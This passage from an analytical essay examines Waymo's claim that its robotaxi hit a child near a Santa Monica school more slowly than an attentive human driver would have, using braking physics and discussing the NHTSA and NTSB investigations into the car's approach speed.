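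Waymo's claim concerns one child, so crash rates can't support or refute it. A model has to supply what would have happened with a human driver, since nobody observed that outcome. Victor (2021), in slides about Waymo's methods, describes an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. This driver's response times come from a model fitted to real drivers who were sober and watching the road. Waymo (2022) presents the method as a way to estimate how quickly such a driver would react when a crash is imminent. The comparison keeps the situation the same and replaces the car's response with the imaginary driver's. This is a coupling, like running two policies with the same random seed, where the child's movements are the shared chance event.

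The imaginary, attentive driver is better than most real ones, who are sometimes tired or looking at a phone. The Robot Report describes a test on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which this driver prevented 62% of the crashes and Waymo's system prevented 75%. These two rates alone don't rule out that the imaginary driver would have prevented every crash that Waymo's system didn't.

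A rough calculation shows how the model could arrive at such different impact speeds. A car that starts at speed $v_0$ and brakes at a steady rate $a$ over a distance $d$ hits at a speed $v$ given by

$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad.$$

Suppose both drivers brake hard, at 7 metres per second squared. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers the extra 2.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. Braking 0.3 seconds earlier than the imaginary driver would therefore account for the entire gap between 6 and 14 mph. Waymo's computer could plausibly react that much faster than an attentive person.

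But the comparison starts with the human driver already travelling at 17 mph. If that driver took one second to react and hit the girl at 14 mph, the car must have been about 8.9 metres away when she became a hazard. A driver with the same reaction time who had approached at 12 mph would have stopped in 7.4 metres, before reaching her. The true distance and reaction time may differ, but the example shows that Waymo's figure can be correct and a driver who had slowed down for the school could still have avoided the collision.

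NHTSA's investigation covers the car's approach speed. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the investigation, states that investigators will examine whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. They will also look at speed limits and at how the car behaved after the impact.

The collision happened in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably been speeding moments before. It may have been, but a car that left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph would need only gentle acceleration to reach 17 mph in that distance. Even if the car stayed within both limits, a careful driver might have driven more slowly past a line of cars dropping off children.

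The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March 2026, and The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's investigation in November but gave no findings. Meanwhile, Waymo has built a new model that it says represents how a careful and competent driver "responds to traffic conflicts" (*Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans*, 2026). That wording is closer to the British standard, but it describes what a driver does once there is a conflict, and much of careful driving consists of slowing down before one arises.

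Investigators have better evidence about the girl's case than anyone has about a job seeker's, because cameras recorded her movements and the physics of braking is well understood. They may be able to determine whether a driver approaching at a given speed would have hit her. They can't do the same for people whom human drivers would have injured but Waymo's cars did not, because those people don't appear in any crash report.
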